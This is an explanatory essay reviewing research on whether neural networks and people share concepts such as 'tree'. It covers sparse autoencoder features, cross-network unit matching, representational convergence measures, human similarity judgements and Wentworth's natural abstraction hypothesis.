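Some of the patterns an autoencoder finds might come from the text rather than from what the network has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a new autoencoder on its activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could make little sense of these. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

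*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives a more pessimistic answer, but the two positions can be reconciled. A feature that responds only to the word "nature" has a clear meaning and would score highly on an automatic test of explanations. A random network can have such a feature without understanding nature, because it only has to give different words different activations. High interpretability scores are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a concept.

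For trees, a useful control would be to look for a feature that responds to oaks, pines and willows, even when the text describes a species without naming it, and then repeat the search in the network with shuffled weights. Bricken and colleagues also point to the effects of their features on the model's predictions. The autoencoder's training doesn't use the later part of the model, so if those effects match a feature's meaning, the match must come from what the model has learned.

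### Comparison with simple probes

With the ReLU encoder, a learned feature is a kind of linear probe, since its activation is a weighted sum with a threshold. A probe trained on labelled trees can use any direction in the layer, including the feature's, so the best possible probe does at least as well as the best feature on the probe's training examples. A feature could do better only on new examples, for instance if there were too few labels to train a good probe.

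The tench was the easiest of ten categories for a linear classifier to separate from the rest, but Zhang and colleagues' best single feature for it scored only 0.446 in the dictionary described above. In the example with oaks, a probe would also do better than a single feature, because it would use the first unit to detect every tree, while the absorbed feature would miss all the oaks.

The main reply is that this comparison tests sparse autoencoders on the wrong task. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) whose title recommends using them "to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts". The base64 features support this, because the dictionary contained a feature for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, and nobody would have thought to train a probe for those. The defence works well for exploring a model but less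 well for the claim about trees. People already have that concept and can label examples of it, so a probe followed by an intervention is a more direct test than hoping a dictionary will contain a tree feature.

### Whether features are the parts of meanings

Even if a dictionary contains a clean tree feature, the network may not build the meaning of "oak" out of "tree" and other parts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) rejects that idea in favour of holism, the view that a word has its meaning through its relations to other words. On this view, "tree" means what it does because of how it relates to "shrub", "forest" and "timber". Language models seem to fit this view, since they place words with similar meanings close together.

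The argument for treating features as parts of an activation is that the autoencoder rebuilds the activation by adding features up, so they must be what it is made of. Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild something from pieces doesn't make the pieces units of meaning. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten strips, many strips would be identical, and a small stock of them could be recombined into many words. But we would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

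He then looks at actual features. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four of Bricken and colleagues' features are noticeably active for the word "growing". They respond to forms of "grow", to words ending in "-ing", to words that predict "me" or "myself", and to verbs about the body. The first captures nearly all of the meaning, and the others mostly describe grammar and context. A random sample of features from Gemma 2 2B includes one for salt, one for air conditioning, and one for aviation rules and pilots' credentials, which do not look like basic components of other meanings. Splitting and absorption add to the problem, because both push features towards whatever can be written down most briefly.

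Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful items of the same kind as words and belong in the same web of similarities. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries fit this description. The features nearest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge are for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, and those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away. But a web needs separate points, and there might be infinitely many features because between any two directions there is always a third. Grindrod replies that meanings don't seem to work like that, since nobody expects a meaningful concept halfway between salt and air conditioning.

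The paper strips show that the argument for parts is invalid, but not that its conclusion is false. Grindrod's evidence against the conclusion is a single word, chosen because so few features were active for it, and some short lists of automatic labels. The right angles that Park and colleagues found in Gemma 2B are some evidence for the conclusion, because we would expect them if "tree" consisted of "plant" and something extra.

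The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised an older difficulty for such sums. If "coloured" is part of the meaning of "red", we should be able to remove it and say what remains, but whatever remains still seems to pick out a colour. It is similarly hard to say what "oak" means without "tree". In the oak example, the network's second unit represents exactly this remainder, but the remainder may not be a concept that any person has.

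Holism also changes what it takes for two networks to share a concept. Grindrod describes how researchers treat two systems as representing a word in the same way to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both. By that standard, two networks that each have a tree feature would also need matching features around it, such as those for shrubs, forests and timber, to share the concept.

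## Whether different networks, and people, draw the same boundary around a concept

Two networks could each have a "tree" neuron and still classify different things as trees. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* predicted that this would often happen. The commenter imagined finding the neuron in two networks trained on different data, ideally with different architectures, and showing both networks something only roughly a tree, such as a log, a sapling, a petrified tree or a plastic Christmas tree. The commenter expected the results to depend on the training data, the architecture and possibly the random starting weights.

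The commenter reasoned that some data have one correct division and other data have several. If points come from a few bell-shaped clusters, a learner with enough points can locate the clusters to any precision. But suppose the points evenly fill an L made of three equal squares, one in the corner, one above it and one to its right. One learner could describe the L as a tall rectangle and a square, and another as a wide rectangle and a square. Both descriptions fit perfectly, but they group the corner with different neighbours. Similarly, two networks might agree on whether oaks are trees but disagree on whether logs are.

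### How to run the test

A researcher could test the prediction in four steps.

1. Use one set of labelled pictures to find the unit in each network that best distinguishes ordinary trees from everything else.
2. Check both units on new pictures of ordinary trees. If a unit fails here, its response to a log means little.
3. Put the activations on a common scale, with 0 for the average picture without a tree and 1 for the average ordinary tree.
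4. Show both networks the same borderline pictures and compare the scaled activations.

The table gives invented results.

| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pine | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sapling | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Plastic Christmas tree | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Log | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Car | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the networks classify the oak, the pine and the car the same way, but differ on everything else. Network A's unit might respond to a tree's outline and Network B's to bark.

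The researcher would also need to compare two copies of Network A trained from different random starting weights. If they disagreed just as much, the training data would not be the cause. People disagree about saplings too, so the networks' disagreement is striking only if it is larger than people's. If a network represents trees with several units, the researcher should repeat the test with the best direction in the layer, because single units could differ even between networks that draw the same boundary overall.

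Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether different networks and people draw the same boundary around trees. Researchers have measured three related kinds of agreement. Two networks agree on typical cases if both respond to oaks and not to cars. They agree on similarity structure if they treat the same pairs of things as alike. They agree on boundaries if they include and exclude the same borderline cases.

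Two networks can represent exactly the same similarities between things and still draw different boundaries around a concept. Suppose that both place an oak, a pine, a sapling, a shrub and a daisy on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so all the distances match. If the tree unit is active below 1.5 in the first network and below 2.5 in the second, only the second classifies the sapling as a tree.

### Matching units across networks

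In an early study, *Convergent Learning* (2016), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared networks with different random starting weights and found that only some features recurred reliably.

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid and colleagues (2023) searched for matching units in much more varied networks. Their eight networks were a classifier trained on labels, three networks trained without labels, a version of CLIP and three image generators. They produced 1,600 pictures with a generator, ran another network on them, and enlarged the activation maps to a common size. They then calculated the correlation between every unit in the generator and every unit in the other network, over all pictures and positions. Two units counted as a match if each was among the five units most correlated with the other.

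Matching several networks to one generator typically revealed about 50 shared concepts for a given kind of picture. In a picture of a person with a fish, matched units responded to the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, but also to contours, shading and skin tone. These matches are good evidence that some units recur across architectures and kinds of training. The method matched units without labels, so it couldn't favour concepts that people have words for.

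In one example, Dravid and colleagues removed the trees from a generated picture. They chose matched units by hand, set lower target activations for them, and searched for new random inputs that would make the generator produce those activations. Because the search changed the generator's input rather than switching the units off, the result shows that the units' activity is correlated with trees, but not that the units produce them.

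Correlation between two units is a weak test of whether they draw the same boundary, because borderline cases are rare. Suppose that 1,000 pictures include 100 ordinary trees and 10 borderline cases. One unit outputs 1 for all 110 and 0 for the rest, while another outputs 1 only for the ordinary trees. The units disagree about every borderline case, yet their correlation is 0.95.

Units in different networks can also share a boundary that people would reject. In one picture from Dravid and colleagues, a dog's tongue isn't visible, but matched units in a generator and in a network trained without labels were both active where the tongue would normally be. The units may respond partly to what usually surrounds a tongue. Two matched tree units could similarly both be active on a patch of garden that has no tree.

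Researchers have since matched units in larger networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of matches in several families of language models with about 1 to 14 billion weights. It also gives matches between diffusion generators and CLIP-style networks at five sizes, although Dravid and colleagues had found none in diffusion models. The image examples are again the pictures that activate the units most, so they are evidence of agreement on typical cases.

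Learned features are harder to match, because training a dictionary twice on the same network can produce different features. So a feature may exist in two networks but appear in only one of their dictionaries. To avoid this, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained a single sparse autoencoder on several vision networks at once, so that the networks share one list of features.

### Dimensions that recur across 162 networks

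Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, compared networks without matching individual units. They ran 162 vision networks on 22,248 photographs from the THINGS collection, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they calculated how similar every two photographs were in the layer before the output, then summarised these similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number that is zero or higher. Multiplying two photographs' numbers on each dimension and adding up the products approximates their similarity.

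The researchers paired each network's 50 dimensions with those of every other network and measured how closely the values in each pair matched. A dimension's universality is its average match, corrected for chance, where 1 would mean that every network has exactly the same dimension. Repeated runs on one network reached about 0.84, which is the practical maximum. The highest universality score was 0.54, nearly two thirds of that maximum.

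If two networks each had an animal dimension that gave equal weight to 100 photographs and none to the others, and they shared 73 of those photographs, the match would be 0.53 before the correction. A score of 0.54 therefore indicates a large shared core, but the networks' boundaries could still differ considerably.

People found the dimensions shared by many networks much easier to interpret. Online workers saw no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped objects by what they were, while dimensions found in only a few networks often varied between photographs of the same kind of object, perhaps with colour or viewpoint.

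Neither a network's size nor its accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were, and architecture had no clear effect. The training task did matter among 25 networks with the same design and training pictures. Those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and one trained to remove noise had the fewest. All 25 scored low on universality compared with the full set.

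Universal dimensions were no more important to a network's similarity structure than the others. So the networks share part of their structure, but differ in parts that matter just as much to how they group pictures. Mahner and colleagues also caution that people built these networks for tasks they find useful, so the networks may not represent all the ways a system could learn to see.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

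*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) claims more broadly that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. This should hold even when one network learns from pictures and another from text.

They compared such networks using pictures with captions. Take a photograph of an oak and its caption. In the vision network, find the ten photographs whose activations are closest to those of the oak photograph. In the language model, find the ten captions closest to the oak's caption. If three of the ten photographs belong to three of the ten captions, the oak scores 0.3. The overall score is the average over all n picture–caption pairs:

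mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / k

Here Vᵢ and Lᵢ are the sets of neighbours of pair i in the two networks, and k is the number of neighbours, usually ten. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, on average. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models scored higher when compared with vision networks. The score measures only how much two networks agree on which other pairs are most similar to each pair.

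*Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, a commentary on the debate, explains why such networks might converge. The argument starts from how often two things occur together, compared with chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If trees and lawns each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 5%, five times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 5, or about 1.6. Some training methods teach a network to place matching items close together and others far apart. In theory, the similarities in such a network approximate PMI plus a constant. If trees and lawns tend to occur together in the world, they will also do so in photographs and descriptions, so networks trained on either should learn the same similarities.

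The argument assumes that pictures and captions both preserve everything relevant about the scene, but captions rarely do. The caption "our Christmas tree" doesn't reveal whether the tree is plastic, and a photograph might not either. Information about borderline cases is particularly easy to lose, so the argument gives less reason to expect agreement on them than on typical trees.

### Correcting the similarity scores

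Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that much of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Brbić says in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the team began by asking why two untrained networks should have a similarity score above zero.

Larger networks look more similar partly because their layers are usually wider. A popular score called CKA compares all the pairwise similarities in two layers at once, and it depends on squared correlations between their units. Even unrelated units have small accidental correlations, and squares are never negative, so these add up instead of cancelling out. The resulting score grows roughly with the number of units divided by the number of pictures, so wider layers score higher even if the networks have learned nothing in common.

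The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures in one network, so that a photograph of an oak might be compared with a caption about a train. They recalculated the score for many shuffles, and found the threshold τ that unrelated data exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

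corrected score = max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score. If s is 0.3 and τ is 0.2, the corrected score is 0.125. When a study reports the best match over all layers, the researcher has to find the best match again for every shuffle.

In experiments with independent random numbers in place of layers, the original scores were above zero and the corrected ones stayed at zero. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues with 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, and the researchers saw no systematic increase in the corrected scores with model size. The correlation between capability and the mutual nearest neighbours score stayed near 0.85 after the correction.

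So the networks increasingly agree on which things are near each other, but not on how near they are. After the correction, a version of CKA that is sensitive to distances between close neighbours showed no agreement. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also found growing agreement on neighbours between language models and networks trained on video, once the video networks were large enough.

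### Larger collections and stricter matches

Whether two networks agree on a picture's nearest neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, there may be only a few trees besides the oak, so any two reasonable networks would place those nearest to it. Among millions of pictures, there are thousands of other trees, and two networks may place different ones nearest to the oak.

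Koepke and colleagues (2026) tried such larger collections, according to *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*. When only the single nearest neighbour counted, the score for vision and language networks fell from about 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to about 0.001 with 15 million. That is still some 15,000 times higher than chance, which would give about 0.00000007 in the larger collection. The networks clearly share something, but their nearest neighbours rarely match when there are many good candidates.

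Another test supports this interpretation. As the collection grew, a vision network found a nearest neighbour of the same class 46% of the time, and a language model did so 58% of the time. The two agreed on the exact neighbour only about 11% of the time, however large the collection was. Both can therefore group trees together but arrange them differently within the group. Some of the disagreement may also come from the captions, since many captions could fit one picture. Vision networks of different sizes still agreed with each other in the larger collections.

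*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found a comparable weakening when the networks also had to agree on how similar two things were. Under a loose standard, larger vision networks generally agreed more with language models. As the standard became stricter, agreement fell and network size made less difference. These results don't test the commenter's prediction, but they make it more plausible, since a boundary between trees and shrubs can depend on small differences in similarity.

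### Similarity judgements by people and language models

Psychologists often study how people group things by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. For an oak, a pine and a car, nearly everyone would choose the car, which implies that they see the oak and the pine as the most similar pair.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave this task to two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The 1,854 objects from THINGS form 1.06 billion possible groups of three. The researchers collected judgements on about 4.7 million of these groups from each model, to compare with the same number of existing human judgements.

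They then gave each object 66 non-negative numbers and adjusted these to predict the choices. For example, suppose an oak scores 3 for "plant" and 0 for "food", an apple scores 2 and 2, and a spoon scores 0 and 1. Multiplying two objects' scores for each property and adding the results gives a similarity of 6 for the oak and the apple, 2 for the apple and the spoon, and 0 for the oak and the spoon. The oak and the apple are the most similar pair, so the predicted odd one out is the spoon.

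| Source of the choices | Choices predicted correctly | Estimated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and the maximum possible accuracy is well below 100% because the same three objects don't always get the same answer. The table shows that 66 numbers summarise each source's own choices fairly well, but it doesn't show whether different sources make the same choices.

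Du and colleagues compared models with people on the similarities among 48 objects. The correlation with human similarities was 0.70 for choices by Qwen2-VL, a model that handles pictures and text, and 0.51 for choices by the text model Llama 3.1. When they calculated similarities from the models' internal activations instead, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.49. By this simple measure, Qwen2-VL's activations matched people considerably less well than its choices did, so a study of answers alone could overstate how closely a model's internal representation matches people's.

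Most of the 66 dimensions had a recognisable meaning. Dimensions for animals, food and technology appeared in both models and in people. Others appeared only in people, including white, red, tubular and spherical. The models had dimensions of their own for vegetables, livestock and headwear. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists "plant-related", "outdoors" and "wood-related or brown" among the human dimensions. A tree could score on all three, so these scores can place trees near each other without defining what a tree is.

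*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found a partial match when it used Llama 3 70B's representations to predict human similarity judgements. The model diverged from people on visual properties, which is unsurprising because it learned from text. This fits with the dimensions for colour and shape that Du and colleagues found only in humans.

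Training on language can nevertheless bring a vision network closer to people. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compared networks with the same architecture, training data and random starting weights, some of which learned to name categories while others learned from a language model's representations. The networks trained on language representations matched human similarity judgements better. The researchers suggest that category labels discard relations between things, because training treats all wrong labels alike. For example, a network shown an oak gets no more credit for answering "pine" than for answering "car".

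Across the 162 vision networks, those with more universal dimensions (ones that other networks share) predicted human odd-one-out choices better (correlation 0.76). But the agreement with people was modest. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted 42% of human choices and the other half predicted 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. All of these studies measure which objects are treated as similar, and the objects in THINGS are mostly clear examples of their kind.

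### An animal dimension that leaves out animals

The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* describes the closest result to a boundary test, which comes from an earlier study by Mahner and others. The researchers derived dimensions from odd-one-out choices made by vision networks and from about five million made by people. One of the networks' dimensions seemed to be about animals. To check this, they examined which parts of the pictures the network used, generated new pictures to match the dimension, and edited pictures to remove it. All three checks supported a clear interpretation.

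But compared with the matching human dimension, the network's dimension left out many pictures of animals and included many that showed no animal. The checks had produced a fitting name for the dimension but had not revealed that its boundary was in the wrong place. A tree unit that passes the same checks could have the same fault. However, this result concerns a dimension that summarises similarity choices, and a probe trained on the network's activations might separate animals from other things much better.

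*Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (2025) also found that networks and people can share a similarity structure but make different choices. More than 200 networks, as well as macaques, children and adults, did tasks in which they chose the picture that goes with a sample. As the tasks became more abstract, the networks' choices, like the monkeys', moved further from those of adults. The networks' similarity structure still overlapped with that of every human group, so a match in similarity structure does not reliably predict how a network will decide a particular case.

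### Texture instead of shape

Standard image classifiers tend to rely more on texture than people do, which could move their boundary for "tree" in a predictable direction. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually named the shape, while standard classifiers usually named the texture. A tree unit that depends on texture should respond to a log but not to a smooth plastic tree, like the unit in Network B.

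Newer networks have reduced this difference but not removed it. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that many kinds of vision model still rely on superficial features when they compare objects. Given pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most of the models choose the cat because they put more weight on texture and background colour.

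Lampinen, Greff and their colleagues reduced the mismatch with further training. They trained a small addition to an existing vision model on the human judgements from THINGS. They then used this model to produce millions of human-like judgements about a million other pictures, and trained more models on those judgements. The resulting models agreed with people much more often, including on a newly collected set of odd-one-out judgements, and were better at learning a category from a single picture.

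The retrained models were also less certain about choices that took people longer to make, which suggests that they had learned something about which cases are borderline, not only about typical ones. This doesn't show that they would put a sapling or a log on the same side of the boundary as people do. Because the models learned from human judgements, their agreement with people is also weaker evidence than agreement that arose without such training.

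### Boundaries that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are pictures altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice, so the network's boundary must run very close to some pictures that people consider typical.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit takes a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour picture, where each number runs from 0 to 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each number by 1/255, one step of brightness on an ordinary screen. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel out, and the sum typically moves by about 0.015. But if the attacker raises every number with a positive weight and lowers every number with a negative one, the sum moves by about 5.9. Real networks have many layers, but over such small changes they often behave enough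 like a weighted sum for the same method to work.

Researchers can make networks harder to fool by training them on altered pictures. In standard tests up to 2025, this reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Lampinen and Greff report improvements on unfamiliar kinds of picture rather than on deliberate attacks, so their results don't show that human-like similarity judgements would solve the problem.

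Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that an adversarial example, a picture altered to fool one network, can also fool another network trained on different pictures. The networks then agree with each other but not with people, as with the missing dog's tongue. If two networks gave the same answer about a plastic Christmas tree, the commenter's prediction would be wrong for that picture, but a researcher would still have to ask people whether they agreed.

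## The argument from tree units to abstractions that different minds share

Networks largely agree with each other, and partly with people, about typical objects. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth attributed such agreement to how the world is organised rather than to how people build networks. His argument has five steps.

1. A model can predict a forest perfectly without a simple embedding of "tree", as a simulation of every molecule would.
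2. Neural networks with different architectures and training data have such an embedding anyway.
3. Something must cause this, and because it happens in a fair variety of networks, the cause can't be a peculiarity of one of them.
4. The best explanation is that "tree" summarises the information about part of the world that matters far away, and drops the rest.
5. Any predictor with limited capacity gains from such summaries, so different learners, including people, should arrive at the same ones.

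The reference page *Natural Abstraction* distinguishes two claims. The first, about the world, is that it allows summaries far simpler than the systems they describe, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. The second, about learners, is that a wide variety of them reason with roughly the same summaries. The first claim could be true and the second false if some learners had no reason to use the summaries. Learners could also agree merely because people trained them in similar ways.

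### Information at a distance

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes a table of hard balls that bounce without losing energy. Each collision roughly doubles any uncertainty about a ball's path. At that rate, a one-nanometre error in a ball's position would grow to about 3 centimetres after 25 collisions. Predictions of the positions soon become useless, but the total energy stays the same, so a summary for later use should keep the energy and drop the positions.

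*Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gives the example of someone typing "4+3" into a computer. To predict what the computer will display, we need only the sum. More than a few microns from the part of the processor that does the addition, the exact voltages there matter only through the high-level information they carry. Similarly, the noise of air molecules wipes out any trace of where each molecule in a tree's trunk was, but the tree's species still affects what a distant observer sees. Knowing the species also helps to predict what other trees are like.

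Wentworth's telephone theorem applies this idea to worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. As information spreads outwards, only the part that each step preserves almost perfectly remains relevant at great distances. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes along a chain, and each link reverses it 10% of the time. After n links it is right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ, which is 90% after one link, 55% after ten and 51% after twenty. But if each link carries 101 copies, and each receiver passes on the majority answer, the message almost never goes wrong.

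Information that travels far therefore tends to exist in many places. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the example of a gear. Its rotation speed can be measured at any of many small patches of metal, and that speed predicts how the other patches move. The post argues that defining an abstraction by this redundancy is equivalent to defining it by information at a distance.

### When two learners' concepts must correspond

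In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each learner explains X₁ and X₂ with a latent, a quantity inferred rather than observed. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: to someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
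- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring it in either of two well-separated regions gives the temperature of both, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in the other.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent must include all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Alice's latent is part of that information. No other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so each of them must determine Alice's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

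Suppose two leaves come from one tree, in a wood where half the trees are oaks and half are birches, and each leaf reveals the species. If the leaves have nothing else in common, the species is a natural latent, but "tree" isn't. Someone who knows only that both leaves came from the same tree gives the second an even chance of being an oak leaf. Seeing that the first is an oak leaf makes them certain that the second is too, so "tree" fails the mediation condition. To get "tree" from this mathematics, we would need observations that share the general category but not the species. Wentworth and Lorell's main examples of natural latents are a gas, a biased die and a process with a slowly changing part, so they leave open whether "tree" qualifies.

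A natural latent doesn't always exist, and the theorem also requires the two learners to agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. It guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but the translation may not be simple, so Bob's network could contain Alice's concept without having a unit or direction for it. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to represent natural latents, because these are the smallest summaries that connect the two parts, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem. *Natural Abstractions* therefore separates the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from the mathematical description of those abstractions.

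### How well the steps hold

The first step of the argument is sound. In the interview, Wentworth also gives the example of a system that encrypts its input and decrypts its output. It could perform perfectly while everything in between looked like noise. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' rotation experiment, a classifier worked about as well with rotated activations, even though they were much harder to interpret.

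The evidence for the second step is stronger for directions and small sets of units than for single neurons. This is enough for Wentworth's argument, since he allowed for a few neurons. The third step is weaker because it needs more varied networks. Nearly all of these networks learned by gradually adjusting their weights, using photographs or text that people produced, so the similarities between them could have several causes besides the structure of the world.

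For the fifth step, Wentworth points to babies, who learn what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures made of a million black or white dots, and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to divide them into apples and everything else. Babies can't choose among so many by trial and error, so they must already favour a small set of candidate concepts. This is good evidence that people share such a set, but the set could come from the human brain rather than from the world. Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics did not yet address which kinds of learner would converge.

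### Rival explanations of a tree unit

Researchers who search with human labels can find only human concepts. If a network had a tree unit and a thousand units for things nobody has a word for, they would find only the tree unit. This bias undermines the claim that networks mostly learn human concepts. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they learn "tree", because a search for trees can fail.

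A good control would be to search for units that match categories nobody uses, such as "head or thumb but not any other body part", which one commenter on Wentworth's essay suggested. If researchers found units for many such categories as often as for equally common human ones, the tree unit would be weak evidence that different minds share abstractions. Defenders of the hypothesis can already cite comparisons that don't start from labels. In Mahner and colleagues' study, people found the dimensions that many networks share much easier to interpret than those found in only a few, a difference that the search method can't explain.

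People also choose the training data. They photograph what interests them, using cameras built for the light that human eyes can see, and write captions about what they think is worth mentioning. To test whether this explains the tree unit, a researcher could train a network without captions on pictures that nobody framed, such as those from a camera on a wandering animal. If the pictures often showed trees but the network formed no simple embedding for them, human selection would be the better explanation. The church generator is weak evidence against that explanation, because the people who took its training photos were presumably interested in the churches, and many of the trees just happened to be there.

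Wentworth accepts that concepts depend on data. In his example, people who have never seen snow probably lack the concept, but would immediately recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing if they saw it. On this view, a learner's data affects which natural abstractions it encounters, but doesn't create them.

The training task could be responsible too, since learning to name objects or scenes rewards a network for separating the categories that people care about. This would explain why Bau, Zhou and colleagues found few object detectors in networks trained without labels. Defenders can reply that those networks were weak, and that the church generator developed tree units without having to name anything. Better networks trained without labels could test these explanations. If the categories come from the world, object units should become more common as these networks improve at prediction,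 but if they come from the task, the gap between networks trained with and without labels should remain.

The last alternative explanation is the network's architecture, because a convolutional network is built to find compact patterns that recur. The commenter who gave the "head or thumb" example called learned patterns "a joint property of the world and an inductive bias". An inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. A researcher could test this explanation by training a network that has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If that network also formed a simple embedding of "tree", a built-in preference for local patterns couldn't be the cause.

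Wentworth can answer that a preference for local patterns suits the world, because physical things directly affect only what is near them. This is a reasonable defence of compact objects as natural abstractions, but it doesn't explain why a concept would occupy a single unit. Zhou and colleagues' classifier had far fewer concept detectors with batch normalisation, even though the photographs were the same. Whether a concept is concentrated in one unit therefore depends at least partly on the network's design.

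### One set of abstractions or several useful ones

The strict version of the hypothesis is that capable learners converge on a unique set of natural abstractions. A looser version is that the world offers a limited number of useful abstractions and each learner uses some of them. If two well-trained networks separate trees from other things differently, that is a problem for the strict version. Under the looser version, the networks may have learned different useful categories, and a learner with enough concepts will probably have the human ones among them.

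In AXRP, Wentworth says that it helps to group whales with fish when thinking about their body shape, and with mammals when thinking about their genes or metabolism. He adds that natural categories can overlap. Similarly, a network trained on photographs has reason to group a palm with an oak, while one trained on DNA has more reason to group the palm with grass. Both groupings are useful, so the looser version fits this case better.

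Adam Shimi, commenting on Wentworth's essay, suspected that the examples show only that networks understand trees visually. A learner that received sounds or the positions of atoms might not form the same category. Wentworth replied that information that survives over a distance usually does so mainly because it travels through many channels. His reply is plausible for a tree's species, which affects its leaves, bark, timber and genes. It is less plausible for the general category of trees, because trees belong to many separate branches of the plant family tree.

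Wentworth also argued that predictors with limited computing power would converge on the same concept of a tree. A learner that used "green mass" as its concept of a tree would need separate models for trees in autumn and winter, or would predict them badly. This argument rules out crude substitutes, but not similar tree concepts that treat palms or saplings differently.

He also answered the problem of borderline cases by suggesting that "tree" could be precise in the way a bell-shaped cluster of points is, with an exact centre and spread but a blurred edge. Two networks might then share the category but use different cut-offs for saplings. But if one network responds to a tree's outline and the other to bark, they have different categories, and changing the cut-offs won't make them agree.

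### Convergent abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that learners often converge but compares this to how sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both needed to move through water quickly and efficiently. That shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with a very different body. By analogy, learners form similar concepts when they share data and face similar pressures, and the similarity may disappear if their architecture or training changes.

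The most general pressure is to save memory. An exact description of an apple's atoms would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict what it will do. According to the essay, nearly all learners should therefore represent solid objects, and those that study Earth or train on human data should also represent concepts such as apples, chairs and promises. "Tree" presumably belongs in this second group.

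Its main evidence comes from adversarial examples, such as a picture of an apple that a standard classifier labels a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. An attacker could fool these classifiers only by making changes that people could understand, such as giving a cloud a dark outline so that its white parts looked like snow on a mountain. Changing the classifiers, without changing the world they learned about, had moved their category boundaries closer to human ones.

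This is strong evidence that convergence depends on more than the world. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that the standard classifiers had failed to find the natural boundary and that the new ones came closer. But the defender would then need a way to identify the natural boundary other than by its resemblance to the human one. Otherwise, any disagreement between a network and people would count as the network's failure rather than as evidence against the hypothesis.

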